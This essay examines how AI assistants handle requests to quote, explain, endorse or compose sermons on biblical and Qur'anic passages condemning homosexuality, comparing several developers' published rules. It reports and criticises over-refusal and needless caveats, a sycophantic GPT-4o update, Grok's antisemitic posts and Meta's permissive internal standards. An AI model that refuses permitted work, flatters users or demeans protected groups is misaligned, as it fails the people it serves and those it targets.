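# Quoting, explaining, endorsing and composing: how AI assistants handle scriptural condemnations of homosexuality

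## What are the four requests, and which texts do they concern?

AI assistants are chatbots that run on language models; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Some of the religious questions people ask them concern passages in the Bible and the Qur'an that condemn sex between men and, in one case, between women. The companies that make the models (the developers) broadly want their assistants to serve people of every faith and also to avoid demeaning anyone for being gay. These passages make it hard to do both, and how hard depends on what the user wants the assistant to do with the passage.

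A user might send an assistant four messages about Romans 1:26–27, where the apostle Paul describes women and men giving up "natural intercourse" for "unnatural". The user asks the assistant, in turn, to quote the verses, explain how a conservative church reads them, say whether that reading is right, and write Sunday's sermon on it. Each request requires the assistant to produce something different, in a different voice.

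Quoting means reproducing Paul's words in a published translation, and the assistant's only contribution is choosing which one. Explaining means reporting, in new sentences, what other people believe. Endorsing means giving a verdict in the assistant's own voice, which could be a single "yes". Composing means writing a sermon that preaches the teaching as true, in the voice of the pastor who will deliver it. A defender of sermon-writing would insist that the assistant asserts none of the sermon's sentences, even though it wrote them all.

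Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A man who tells his neighbour "what you do is an abomination" uses the word "abomination", while a lecturer who tells a class that the word appears in Leviticus 18:22 mentions it. Quoting and explaining look like mention, and endorsing is plainly use. Composing a sermon is harder to classify, because the assistant only drafts the words that the pastor will use. An assistant usually signals mention by attributing the words to another speaker ("Leviticus says", "Catholics teach"). A later section takes up the harder question of whether attribution also settles who is responsible for the words.

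### What the passages contain

The argument relies mostly on six passages. In the table, Leviticus and 1 Corinthians follow the Bible published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB, *Leviticus* and *1 Corinthians*). Romans follows the New Revised Standard Version Updated Edition (NRSVue), a translation with ties to mainline Protestantism. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical website, quotes the NRSVue at length. The Qur'an follows the Sahih International translation in *Surat Al-A'rāf (The Heights)*.

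| Passage | Acts | Persons | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leviticus 18:22 | A man lying "with a male as with a woman", which is "an abomination" | Addresses Israelites and resident foreigners; names no type of person | Under 18:29, being "cut off from the people", as for every offence in the list |
| Leviticus 20:13 | The same act | Holds both men guilty | Death for both |
| Romans 1:26–27 | "Unnatural" intercourse by women and men; "shameless acts" between men | People whom God gave over to "dishonorable passions" | "The due penalty for their error", with no human judge |
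| 1 Corinthians 6:9–10 | None described; two disputed Greek nouns in a list | Types of wrongdoer, beside thieves, drunkards and slanderers | Exclusion from the kingdom of God |
| 1 Timothy 1:10 | None described; one of the same two nouns | A type of lawbreaker, beside murderers, slave traders and liars | None stated |
| Qur'an 7:80–84 | Approaching "men with desire, instead of women" | Lot's people, "a transgressing people" | A rain of stones, sent by God |

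Leviticus 20:13 is the only one of the six texts that orders people to kill anyone. The same chapter also imposes death for adultery with a neighbour's wife and for cursing one's father or mother, but a couple who have sex during the woman's period are only "cut off". According to the USCCB notes to the chapter, the reason for the different penalties is unclear. An assistant asked to "quote Leviticus on homosexuality" could therefore quote either the prohibition in chapter 18 or the death sentence in chapter 20.

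The Qur'an has a further verse on punishment, al-Nisā' 16. In the translation in Fordham University's online sourcebooks, believers are to "hurt them both" if two "(men)" commit the offence, and to leave them alone if they repent and amend. The word "men" is in brackets in the translation. In practice, according to an Open University course on the subject, extreme punishments seem to have been rare in Muslim societies before the nineteenth century, and the medieval Andalusian jurist Ibn Hazm thought same-sex relationships were a problem only if they disrupted society.

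The passages describe acts, or name people by their acts, and none has a word for a lasting sexual orientation. The term "homosexuality" dates only from 1869, when it appeared in a German pamphlet on the Prussian penal code, according to a history cited in John Granger Cook's *μαλακοί and ἀρσενοκοῖται* (2019). Calling an act sinful, calling a class of people vile and calling for their deaths are three different things under any rule against hateful content, meaning text that demeans or dehumanizes people for a trait such as religion or orientation. The scriptures call acts sinful, and Leviticus 20:13 also calls for death. Most of the trouble over calling a class of people vile comes from how readers and translators have interpreted the passages.

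### The traditional teaching

Many religious bodies hold that same-sex sexual acts are sinful. Their official statements are more careful than popular versions of this teaching and differ from one another on the points that the table separates.

The Catholic Church sets out its position in paragraphs 2357 to 2359 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which the USCCB publishes in English. Paragraph 2357 says that homosexual acts are "intrinsically disordered", contrary to natural law and closed "to the gift of life", and that they can never be approved. The footnote to this claim cites the story of Sodom and the three passages from Paul's letters, but not Leviticus. Paragraph 2358 calls the inclination "objectively disordered" and says it is a trial for most people who have it. It also says that people with the inclination "must be accepted with respect, compassion, and sensitivity",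 without "unjust discrimination". Paragraph 2359 calls them to chastity.

Even this text has more than one wording. An online concordance of the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* preserves an earlier English version of paragraph 2358, which includes the sentence "They do not choose their homosexual condition". The current version replaces that sentence with the clause about an objectively disordered inclination. An assistant that recites the paragraph from memory could produce either version, and a Catholic reader would notice the difference.

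The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, is much briefer. Its confession of faith, the *Baptist Faith and Message 2000* (2000), tells Christians to oppose "all forms of sexual immorality, including adultery, homosexuality, and pornography", and defines marriage as the union of one man and one woman. It does not distinguish between homosexual inclination and homosexual acts. A resolution against same-sex marriage (Southern Baptist Convention, 2003) refers to "a homosexual lifestyle, which the Bible calls sinful and dangerous" to individuals and to society, and cites Romans, 1 Corinthians and Leviticus 18:22. The resolution *On Restoring Moral Clarity through God's Design* (2025), which never uses the word "homosexuality", calls for the reversal of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court ruling that established same-sex marriage across the United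 States, and also calls on Baptists to love all their neighbours as bearers of God's image.

No central authority defines the mainstream Sunni position, but in May 2023 more than 300 imams, scholars and community leaders in North America signed a joint statement, "Navigating Differences", which the Muslim organisation Sound Vision (2023) reproduces. The signatories hold that the Qur'an explicitly condemns same-sex relations, and that the prohibition rests on *ijmāʿ*, a consensus of scholars that no later authority can revise. They say God judges people for what they do and say, not for involuntary feelings, so a Muslim who has same-sex desires but restrains them has done nothing wrong and may even earn merit by the struggle. They are strictest about identity, and hold that a Muslim may not take pride in a label that refers to a sin. They also acknowledge the constitutional right of gay people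 to live in peace and free from abuse.

All of these bodies condemn the acts, and none of them calls for punishment in these statements. Only the Catholic text both describes the inclination as disordered and requires respect for the person in the same paragraph. An explanation that included only one of these points would misrepresent the paragraph.

### The affirming reading, and the fight over one Greek word

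Most affirming readers are believers too. They hold that the same scriptures do not condemn loving same-sex relationships today, and they usually argue this by asking which same-sex practices the writers knew. The Reformation Project, an American group that argues for this reading, points out that the most common forms of same-sex behaviour in the ancient world were pederasty, prostitution and sex between masters and slaves. Pederasty was familiar enough that the Jewish philosopher Philo could describe it simply as the union of "males with males". On this view, Paul condemned exploitation and did not have in mind a marriage between two adults of equal standing.

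A related argument concerns the word "unnatural" in Romans. An essay in The Conversation suggests that Paul shared the assumptions of his time that men should be sexually assertive, women passive, and sex at least potentially procreative. Someone who rejects those assumptions about men and women has less reason to accept a conclusion based on them. *The Nature of Unnatural Sex*, a commentary on a Southern Methodist University course blog, also treats Paul's vocabulary as enforcing a division between the sexes.

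Two details in Romans are hard to reconcile with the appeal to exploitation. Paul writes of males with "passionate desires for one another", which is an odd way to describe a slave or a boy prostitute, and he mentions women, whose inclusion pederasty does not explain. The argument about nature fits these details better, but it is harder for a believer to accept, because it means granting that Paul disapproved and attributing his disapproval to the ideas of his age.

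Muslim affirming writers concentrate on Lot. Scott Siraj al-Haqq Kugle argues in *Sexual Diversity in Islam* (2010) that the Qur'an and the Prophet acknowledged sexual diversity. Another affirming article, *Homosexuality*, cites the scholar Suyuti (died 1505), who recorded that Lot's people assaulted travellers to drive them away. If so, their crime was closer to rape and the abuse of guests than to anything a gay couple does. But in 7:81 Lot reproaches his people for desiring men "instead of women" and does not mention travellers. MuslimMatters, a traditionally minded site, has published a long reply to Kugle that addresses his arguments in order and spends its second half on his reading of the Lot story. "Navigating Differences" rejects all such rereadings as "theologically indefensible".

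The most technical dispute is over *arsenokoitai*, one of the two nouns in 1 Corinthians 6:9 and the one repeated in 1 Timothy. Paul is the first known writer to use it, and it combines the Greek words for "male" and "bed". The noun just before it, *malakoi*, literally means "soft ones". Baptist News Global notes that English translations of *malakoi* range from "weakling" to "male prostitutes".

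The traditional case starts from Leviticus. The two halves of *arsenokoitai* appear as separate words in the ancient Greek translation of the verses that forbid lying with a male. Paul knew that translation, so he probably built the noun from them. The Gospel Coalition adds that in other Greek compounds of this type ("mother-bedders", "sister-bedders"), the first half names the partner who is penetrated. "Male-bedders" would then be men who penetrate men, and *malakoi*, the word next to it, would be the men they penetrate. James De Young (1992), in *The Source and NT Meaning of Arsenokoitai*, defends the broader translation "homosexuals" against the objection that it is anachronistic.

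Dale Martin, a New Testament scholar at Yale, argued in *Arsenokoités and Malakos* (1996) that the New Testament gives "little ammunition" to those who want to condemn modern homosexuality. He called it linguistically invalid to find a word's meaning by adding up its parts, since "butterfly," for example, can't be understood from "butter" and "fly." He thought usage was the only reliable guide, and that the surviving uses were too thin to support any definition. A conservative writer at By Faith We Understand thinks Martin is generally correct about words that occur often, but disagrees about rare words, where the parts may be most of the evidence a reader has.

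Cook's article is the fullest reply to Martin. Databases of ancient texts now allow a complete search, and Cook counts 103 occurrences of the word, some of them repetitions. He also finds sixteen uses of a variant spelling in the church father John Chrysostom, contrary to the historian John Boswell's earlier claim that Chrysostom never used the word. He concludes that the evidence best supports the early Latin translation, *masculorum concubitores* or "men who lie with males". The count is less impressive because, according to Bible Odyssey, a site where biblical scholars write for the public, ancient Christian authors mostly repeat Paul's list or put the word in another list without defining it. The ancient translations Cook cites are stronger evidence. A Syriac translator of about the fourth century rendered the term in an early Christian apology as "ones lying with males", so he at least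 thought he knew what it meant.

Bible Odyssey reports that scholars remain divided between deriving the word from Leviticus and reading it as a censure of sexual exploitation. Cook seems to have the better argument about what the noun refers to. But this settles less than either side often assumes, because an affirming reader can accept his translation and still hold that the men Paul knew of were abusers of boys and slaves. The note on 1 Corinthians 6:9 in the bishops' own Bible explains "sodomites" as adult males who had sex with boy prostitutes, yet the Catechism cites the same list to support a prohibition on all homosexual acts.

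English readers meet none of this directly. They meet a rendering, and the renderings vary a great deal:

- "abusers of themselves with mankind" (Tyndale and the King James Version)
- "sexual perverts" (Revised Standard Version)
- "homosexuals" (New American Standard Bible)
- "men who have sex with men" (New International Version, for both nouns together)
- "men who engage in illicit sex" (NRSVue, with a footnote that the Greek is uncertain)

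Whosoever, an online magazine for LGBTQ Christians, dates the first appearance of "homosexual" in a Bible translation to 1946. The Gospel Coalition accuses the NRSVue's translators of removing something Paul wrote, but adds that they left Romans and both verses of Leviticus as clear as before. A request to quote 1 Corinthians 6:9 does not determine an assistant's output, because an accurate quotation may name gay people as a class or not mention them, depending on the translation.

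### Two protected characteristics

Religion and sexual orientation are both protected characteristics, meaning that law or company policy forbids discrimination or hateful speech based on them. In most disputes over hateful content, the target can invoke a protected characteristic and the speaker can claim only a general freedom of speech. Here, both the user who wants the text and the person it condemns can invoke one.

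The believer's strongest complaint against a refusal is that the passage is in a book that a large part of humanity holds sacred, that the user's own church or mosque has held the teaching for centuries, and that a general-purpose tool helps with every other homily but not this one. "Navigating Differences" objects that others treat moral disagreement as bigotry, and its signatories would see a refusal as another instance. The Southern Baptist confession claims a right "to form and propagate opinions in the sphere of religion" without interference, but it claims this right against the state, so the believer needs a further argument for why a company should honour it. Refusals also affect people nobody meant to stop, such as an affirming pastor who has to quote Romans in order to preach against the traditional reading of it.

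When an assistant complies with such a request, the result can affect gay people, including some who have never used the assistant. A gay sixteen-year-old may hear the sermon on Sunday and use the same assistant for homework on Monday. Churches answer that they condemn acts and respect persons. The strongest reply is that for most gay people these acts are part of falling in love and making a home, so a permanent ban on them affects the person as well as the conduct. Even someone who doesn't accept this reply can see that the sermon burdens the listener in a way that it does not burden the user who asked for it.

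The two groups also overlap. In *Building Bridges Between Queer and Normative Muslims*, a queer Muslim author recalls a sister calling their religion "fislam", meaning fake Islam. Such a user could be poorly served by an assistant that won't discuss the verses about Lot, or by one that recites a condemnation as if it were the only form of Islam.

Developers try to settle these conflicts ahead of time in a specification, a published document on how the model should behave. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The specification also determines what counts as over-refusal, which means declining a request that the developer's own rules permit. A refusal can therefore be an over-refusal even though a critic who finds the rules too lax could welcome it.

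### The tasks in between

Real requests are seldom purely for quoting, explaining, endorsing or composing. These four are more accurately seen as points on a scale of how much the assistant contributes, in wording and in commitment, and several common tasks fall between them.

Translating is close to quoting, but the translator has to decide whom the verse condemns. The reference site Translation Insights & Perspectives records that Johannes Jessen's 1933 Low German version of 1 Corinthians 6:9 condemns people who abuse little children or have designs on boys. The version in Ixcatlán Mazatec, a language of Mexico, has "feminine men and men who sleep with feminine men", because the usual word for "homosexual" in that language covers only the passive partner. An assistant asked to translate the Greek into plain English has to make the same choice and can't attribute it to an existing translation.

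Anyone summarizing a text has to decide what to leave out. The Catechism's three paragraphs on homosexuality can be summarized as "the Church teaches that homosexual acts are always wrong" or as "the Church teaches that gay people deserve respect and must live chastely". Both summaries have a basis in the text, but a gay Catholic would hear them very differently.

When an assistant proofreads a user's sermon on Romans, correcting the spelling does not change the message, and most people would not hold a spell-checker responsible for it. But if the user then asks the assistant to tighten the second paragraph, and after that to make the ending more forceful, the assistant is supplying the condemnation by the third request.

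Arguing a side is even closer to composing. A seminary student might ask for the strongest case that *arsenokoitai* means men who have sex with men, and the result could resemble Cook's article, which is persuasive but concerns a point of Greek. The same student might ask for the strongest case that gay relationships are sinful. A pastor could read that text aloud as a sermon after removing the heading that marks it as one side of a debate.

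Endorsing fits the scale less well, because an assistant can commit itself fully to a view in one word, without writing any new argument. A commissioned sermon requires much more text, but its defenders say that writing one does not commit the assistant to its message. A user can also move along the scale in small steps, asking for the verse, then a summary, then an outline and then a finished sermon, so that each request differs only slightly from the one the assistant has just granted.

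## What do developers' written rules say about each request?

Developers have written very little specifically about scripture. The four requests fall under general rules about hateful content, moral opinions and persuasive writing, so readers have to infer from those rules whether an assistant may write a pastor's sermon. OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to test against a particular verse, while some competitors' rules barely cover the subject.

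### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long set of instructions to its models, with worked examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI has revised it several times since the edition of 27 October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a smaller revision on 18 August 2026. In the latest edition, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

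The reorganization seems to have changed little for the four requests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the same red-line principles and fundamentally the same order of authority. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which goes through OpenAI's log of changes, mentions no change to the ban on hateful content.

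Every instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, and neither can any message in a conversation. OpenAI can vary a system-level rule, for instance by the user's age, but operators (which OpenAI calls "developers") and users can't. Operators' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions. The Model Spec also contains defaults at these lower levels. Operators and users have to change a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. For example, OpenAI says that a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

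A diocese that builds an app on an OpenAI model can limit it to questions about the Catechism and have it answer from a Catholic perspective. It can't lift a root-level ban by explaining that everyone who uses the app is a believer. It has much more freedom to add restrictions, because OpenAI gives operators broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict their users too heavily will lose them to competitors. A Bible app that declines to discuss homosexuality at all could therefore be within OpenAI's rules, even though the same refusal from ChatGPT would count as over-refusal.

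Quoted text has no authority, so if a user pastes in the death sentence from Leviticus 20:13, the model should not treat it as an instruction. This rule protects the model against commands hidden in web pages and documents. It does not affect whether the model may repeat the verse to someone who asks for it.

### The ban on hateful content

OpenAI forbids its models to produce hateful content about protected groups, including those defined by religion or sexual orientation, and neither operators nor users can override the ban. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the rule as it stood in February 2025. Hateful content includes "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Models may refer to hateful content if the references are "properly contextualized for critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts"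 and do not "endorse or legitimize" it.

Whether the ban covers scripture depends on what "demeans" means. Leviticus 18:22 condemns only an act, so on an ordinary reading it demeans nobody, although a gay reader may well feel demeaned by it. The Revised Standard Version's "sexual perverts" in 1 Corinthians is harder to defend because it insults people. An assistant that used the phrase in its own voice would break the rule.

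If OpenAI counted one of these verses as hateful content, the exception would protect a student who needed the verse for an essay and a critic who wanted to attack it. It would not clearly protect a believer who wanted to read the verse at morning prayer, because devotion is neither critical nor analytical, and is educational only in a broad sense. That would be an odd result for a company that wants to serve people of every faith. It seems more sensible to interpret the ban as excluding published translations of sacred texts unless the user intends to use them against someone, but this is an inference from the rule's purpose.

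The word "legitimize" creates a similar difficulty for explanations. A good explanation of Catholic teaching shows why thoughtful people hold it, which gives the teaching some legitimacy with readers. If OpenAI meant the word that broadly, its models could not fairly explain any teaching it considered hateful. OpenAI presumably means something narrower, such as presenting a slur as an acceptable way to talk.

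The exception doesn't cover a sermon, because a sermon endorses what it preaches. OpenAI therefore permits a sermon only if the text contains no hateful content. A sermon that calls gay people vile clearly demeans them. A preacher who lists gay sex among other sins, as Paul does, and tells the congregation that they are all sinners has a good case that he demeans no one, but many gay people would say that this sermon demeans them too. OpenAI's definition does not settle which view of "demeans" is correct, and most real sermons on Romans 1 would fall in this disputed area.

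Two of OpenAI's worked examples are relevant, though neither concerns religion. In one, the assistant provides quotations from propaganda with critical framing. In the other, it refuses to write an extremist recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer. The pamphlet falls under a different rule, against extremist agendas that promote violence, so it is weak evidence about ordinary sermons. It is much stronger evidence about a sermon that urges people to carry out the death sentence in Leviticus 20:13. Such a sermon would also breach one of OpenAI's red-line principles, which rules out any use of its models to facilitate violence or persecution.

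The propaganda example fits scripture badly. Critical framing suits a Nazi poster because almost nobody who asks for one wants to be persuaded by it. An assistant that added unrequested criticism to Romans 1:26–27 would be taking sides between the traditional teaching and the affirming reading, which would conflict with OpenAI's own rule on objectivity.

OpenAI announced the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec with a commitment to intellectual freedom. It said people should be able "to explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", and that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would be causing significant harm. A section headed "No topic is off limits" makes the same commitment, subject to the document's bans. The Volokh Conspiracy comments that the document is "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral", which seems right on this subject. The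 ban protects both Baptists and gay people from abuse, but it affects traditional sermons far more than affirming ones, because only the traditional preacher wants to condemn conduct closely tied to a protected characteristic.

### OpenAI's rules on opinions

On moral questions, OpenAI instructs its models to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views by default, without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, which the models should call wrong. This rule is one of the principles under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says these principles are meant to make the models help users reach their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

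"Is homosexuality a sin?" is a moral question on most readings, so by default the model describes what different people believe. "Is homosexual sex a sin according to the Catholic Church?" is a factual question, and the model can answer yes without taking a stance. If a user asks whether the state should execute men for having sex with each other, the model should answer that this would be wrong, even if the user cites Leviticus.

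The human rights exception is less clear about milder positions. An advocate for gay people might argue that a permanent ban on same-sex relationships denies a basic freedom, so OpenAI's models should reject the teaching outright. A believer could reply that a church that teaches its members to abstain violates nobody's rights, because they can leave. The believer's reading fits OpenAI's rule better, because an exception wide enough to cover voluntary religious teaching would leave few divisive moral questions under the default. But the same reasoning wouldn't protect a demand that the state punish people outside the church.

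According to Infobae, the October 2026 edition lets users and operators override the neutral default by explicitly asking for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer such a preference from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This matches OpenAI's definition of a user-level rule. A user can therefore write "answer as a Southern Baptist would" and get a Southern Baptist answer, but someone who mentioned three weeks ago that they belong to a Baptist church, and now asks what Romans 1 means, should get the same answer as anyone else.

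thezvi quotes one of the new examples, which concerns politics. A user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what supporters and critics think of the ruling. The bad one silently adopts the Democratic view. Applied to religion, the example would prevent an assistant from telling a Baptist that the verses condemn homosexuality and a gay Episcopalian that they don't. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that nobody would dispute, and so teach little about difficult cases. The complaint applies here. The example settles what to do with a stated party loyalty, but it leaves open what counts as an explicit request for a perspective. If a user writes "I'm preparing a Bible study for my church, what does this passage teach?", they have arguably named both a purpose and an audience.

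OpenAI has a separate rule on presenting views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. The model should be willing to give the strongest arguments for a position, drawing on reliable sources and inventing nothing. If a position has little evidence behind it, the model should say so and still explain why some people hold it. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph on why traditional family roles matter to society, for a classroom assignment. OpenAI approves of an answer that makes the case and disapproves of one that surveys both sides instead.

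This is OpenAI's closest example to a traditional sermon. It shows that one-sided moral writing is acceptable in principle, including writing on behalf of religious conservatives. But the approved answer praises one kind of family without condemning anyone, and it stays close to explanation by reporting what "some" people value, a qualifier that a sermon would drop. The example makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI wants its models to refuse every traditional sermon, but it doesn't show that they may write the harsher ones.

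Under the October 2026 edition, according to thezvi, the model should also cover all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can. An assistant asked to "quote Leviticus on homosexuality" could therefore give both verses, each with its reference. The model may also point out considerations that a user might care about on reflection, but it should not substitute its own judgment for the user's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. By analogy, an assistant could remind a pastor that gay teenagers may be in the congregation, but it should not refuse to write the sermon he asked for on the grounds that he would regret preaching it.

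The person asking may also be a teenager. OpenAI wrote its under-18 principles to give users aged 13 to 17 a safe and age-appropriate experience. A gay sixteen-year-old who asks whether God hates them deserves more than a neutral list of positions, and the rule on objectivity doesn't prevent a model from responding with care before it describes what churches teach.

### Proofreading and translation under OpenAI's rules

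OpenAI is more lenient with text that a user supplies than with text that its models write from scratch. If a user pastes in a passage and asks for a translation, summary or paraphrase, the model should generally comply, because the user already has the passage and the reworked version adds little harm. This exception overrides only OpenAI's policies on restricted content, such as dangerous technical information, and on sensitive content, which OpenAI allows in suitable contexts. It does not cover prohibited content or override the law.

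The Model Spec groups the ban on hateful content with its policies on sensitive content, so the exception seems to cover a preacher's own draft. An assistant may correct the spelling in a harsh sermon that it would not have written. OpenAI adds that the result should be about as sensitive as the original and no more so, unless the user asks for something different.

The condition also separates proofreading a sermon from writing one. Correcting the spelling is a transformation, and so is tightening a paragraph if the points stay the same. Writing a more forceful ending is new composition, and the ordinary rules on hateful content apply to whatever the model adds.

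Translation works the same way when the meaning of the Greek is agreed. A faithful translation of *arsenokoitai* should be about as condemnatory as Paul's word, but that requires knowing what the word means. Because its meaning is disputed, an honest assistant might have to give one rendering and note the alternative.

### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to thezvi, OpenAI's document mostly lays down rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Anthropic's few absolute prohibitions cover sexual material involving children and catastrophes such as biological weapons, but not hateful content. So Claude has to judge a request for a harsh sermon by weighing its benefits against its harms.

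Anthropic asks Claude to weigh religious freedom, equality and the safety of vulnerable groups, among other values, but does not rank them. For doubtful requests, it suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask for a sermon on Romans 1 are probably preachers, seminarians or curious readers, which favours writing it. This method is less helpful for weighing the sermon's effect on its listeners, because they are not the people making the request.

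The constitution's section on honesty comes closest to the distinction between use and mention. Its rules apply to sincere assertions, which are claims that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Arguing a side, writing persuasively and playing a role set up by the user do not count as lying. Neither does answering within a framework that is clear from context. Anthropic gives a religious example, saying Claude can explain what a teaching means to those who believe it without endorsing it. Of the rules considered here, the one about frameworks applies most directly to the request for an explanation.

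Under the honesty section, Claude does not lie when it writes "God forbids this" for a pastor, because both know the claim is the pastor's. Whether the sermon is harmful is a separate test, which the honesty section does not address, so the section does not by itself permit every commissioned sermon.

Anthropic asks Claude to be as reticent about endorsing views as a judge or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Whether gay sex is sinful seems to be a question of this kind. The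 reticence doesn't seem to cover whether being gay is a mental illness, and Claude should answer that it isn't.

Anthropic's default is less strict than OpenAI's. Anthropic asks Claude to be reserved and allows it to decline, but does not forbid it to answer a user who insists. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognize. A Southern Baptist, for example, should be able to find their own reasons in Claude's account of the traditional teaching.

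Anthropic's constitution also warns against overcaution, which includes refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, moralizing when nobody asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. An assistant that refused to quote Leviticus, or attached a paragraph on inclusion to every quotation, would make several of these mistakes. The warning is weaker when the harm is likely, so someone who thinks condemnatory sermons regularly hurt gay teenagers can accept the whole list and still want Claude to decline to write one.

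Operators can adjust Claude's defaults, including its balance on contested questions, if they plausibly have a legitimate reason. A church could give Claude the persona of a catechist who teaches one doctrine. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should refuse to demean them in ways they would not want. The catechist could tell a gay user what the church teaches about homosexual acts, but could not call the user disgusting.

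Anthropic's usage policy, a separate document that binds customers, forbids them to use Claude to incite hateful behaviour or to promote discriminatory practices against people because of protected attributes, including religion and sexual orientation. The rule on discriminatory practices concerns how people are treated rather than how insulting the language is. Calling gay sex a sin in a sermon does not by itself promote a discriminatory practice, but telling Christian landlords to turn away gay couples does, even if the preacher phrases it politely.

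Some sermons would fall between these two. A sermon supporting the Southern Baptists' 2025 resolution against *Obergefell* would argue that the law should treat gay couples differently, and someone could call that promoting discrimination. But a policy that barred it would also bar one side of an ordinary political debate, which fits poorly with Anthropic's wish for balance. This is less of a problem for OpenAI's ban, because it depends on demeaning language, and a pastor can argue for a change in marriage law without using such language.

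### Google, Meta and xAI

Under Google's policy guidelines, its Gemini app should not produce calls to attack or kill people, statements that dehumanize people or advocate discrimination because of a legally protected characteristic, or suggestions that a protected group is inferior or fundamentally evil. On contested subjects, Google wants the app to offer a range of views unless the user directs it otherwise. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars hate speech but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Neither that list nor OpenAI's exception includes worship.

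Google's wording distinguishes fairly well between sermons. It forbids calling gay people evil, but a sermon that calls an act sinful doesn't claim that anyone is inferior. A sermon on marriage law raises the same doubt as it does under Anthropic's usage policy, because Google also refers to advocating discrimination.

Meta's published rules for its AI models are less useful here because they give no guidance on moral opinions or religious writing. Its acceptable use policy for the Llama models forbids customers to promote harassment, or discrimination in employment, housing, credit and other essential goods. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a fuller, internal document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. Those standards barred Meta's chatbots from producing hate speech but allowed them to write statements that demeaned people for a protected characteristic. One example marked acceptable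 argued that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Standards that allowed this would probably also have allowed a sermon on Leviticus. But Meta never published them as a promise to users, and it said after the report that it was revising them.

A different Meta document mentions homosexuality by name, and people sometimes confuse it with a rule for chatbots. In January 2025 Meta changed its hateful conduct policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta now allows users to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious discourse about homosexuality. The policy governs what people may post. It does not imply that Meta's assistant may write the same allegation for them, because allowing a user's statement is different from composing it.

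xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, asks users in its acceptable use policy to obey the law and do no harm, and leaves most of the detail open. It has also published the standing instructions that it gives Grok. A version from July 2025 encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them well, and xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Neither text contains anything specific enough to decide the four requests. One might guess from the company's general attitude that Grok would write the sermon, but a guess about attitude is a poor substitute for a rule.

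### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and CNA reports the same admission about the October 2026 edition. OpenAI also notes that the public text may leave out some details of its policies. A user who receives a refusal therefore can't tell from the Model Spec alone whether the model misapplied a public rule or followed a more detailed, unpublished one.

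*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow their developers' published guidelines. It divided the guidelines into more than a hundred statements of behaviour, used a language model to write prompts that would test each one, and put the prompts to 16 models from six developers. Other models, including each developer's own, judged whether the answers complied. A company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when judged by another of its models, but the study still found inconsistencies, with gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

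That figure could be too low or too high. A judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is marking, in which case the true gap would be larger. It may also misread a subtle rule and mark a good answer as a failure. The study does show that assistants can fail to give an answer their written rules permit, but it covers behaviour in general, so we can't conclude that they mishandle a fifth of requests about scripture.

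One of the study's examples is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's own specification prohibits. A sycophantic assistant handles requests for endorsement particularly badly. It would tend to tell a conservative user that homosexuality is a sin and an affirming user that it isn't, and both would think a neutral adviser had agreed with them.

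OpenAI has since begun its own testing of how well models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the tests and describes the Spec as "a north star". Such tests can catch a model that writes a demeaning sermon the rules forbid, or one that refuses to quote a verse the rules allow, as some assistants have done.

### The rules compared

The table shows how each developer's rules treat the four requests and proofreading. Cells marked "Inferred" apply a general rule to religious text where no statement from the developer settles the case. The Meta column leaves out Meta's internal standards and its policy on users' posts. Only the cell on explaining under Anthropic's rules is based on wording that mentions religious teaching.

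| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting the passage | Permitted (inferred) | Permitted (inferred) | Permitted (inferred) | Unstated | Unstated |
| Explaining the teaching | Permitted (inferred) | Permitted | Permitted (inferred) | Unstated | Unstated |
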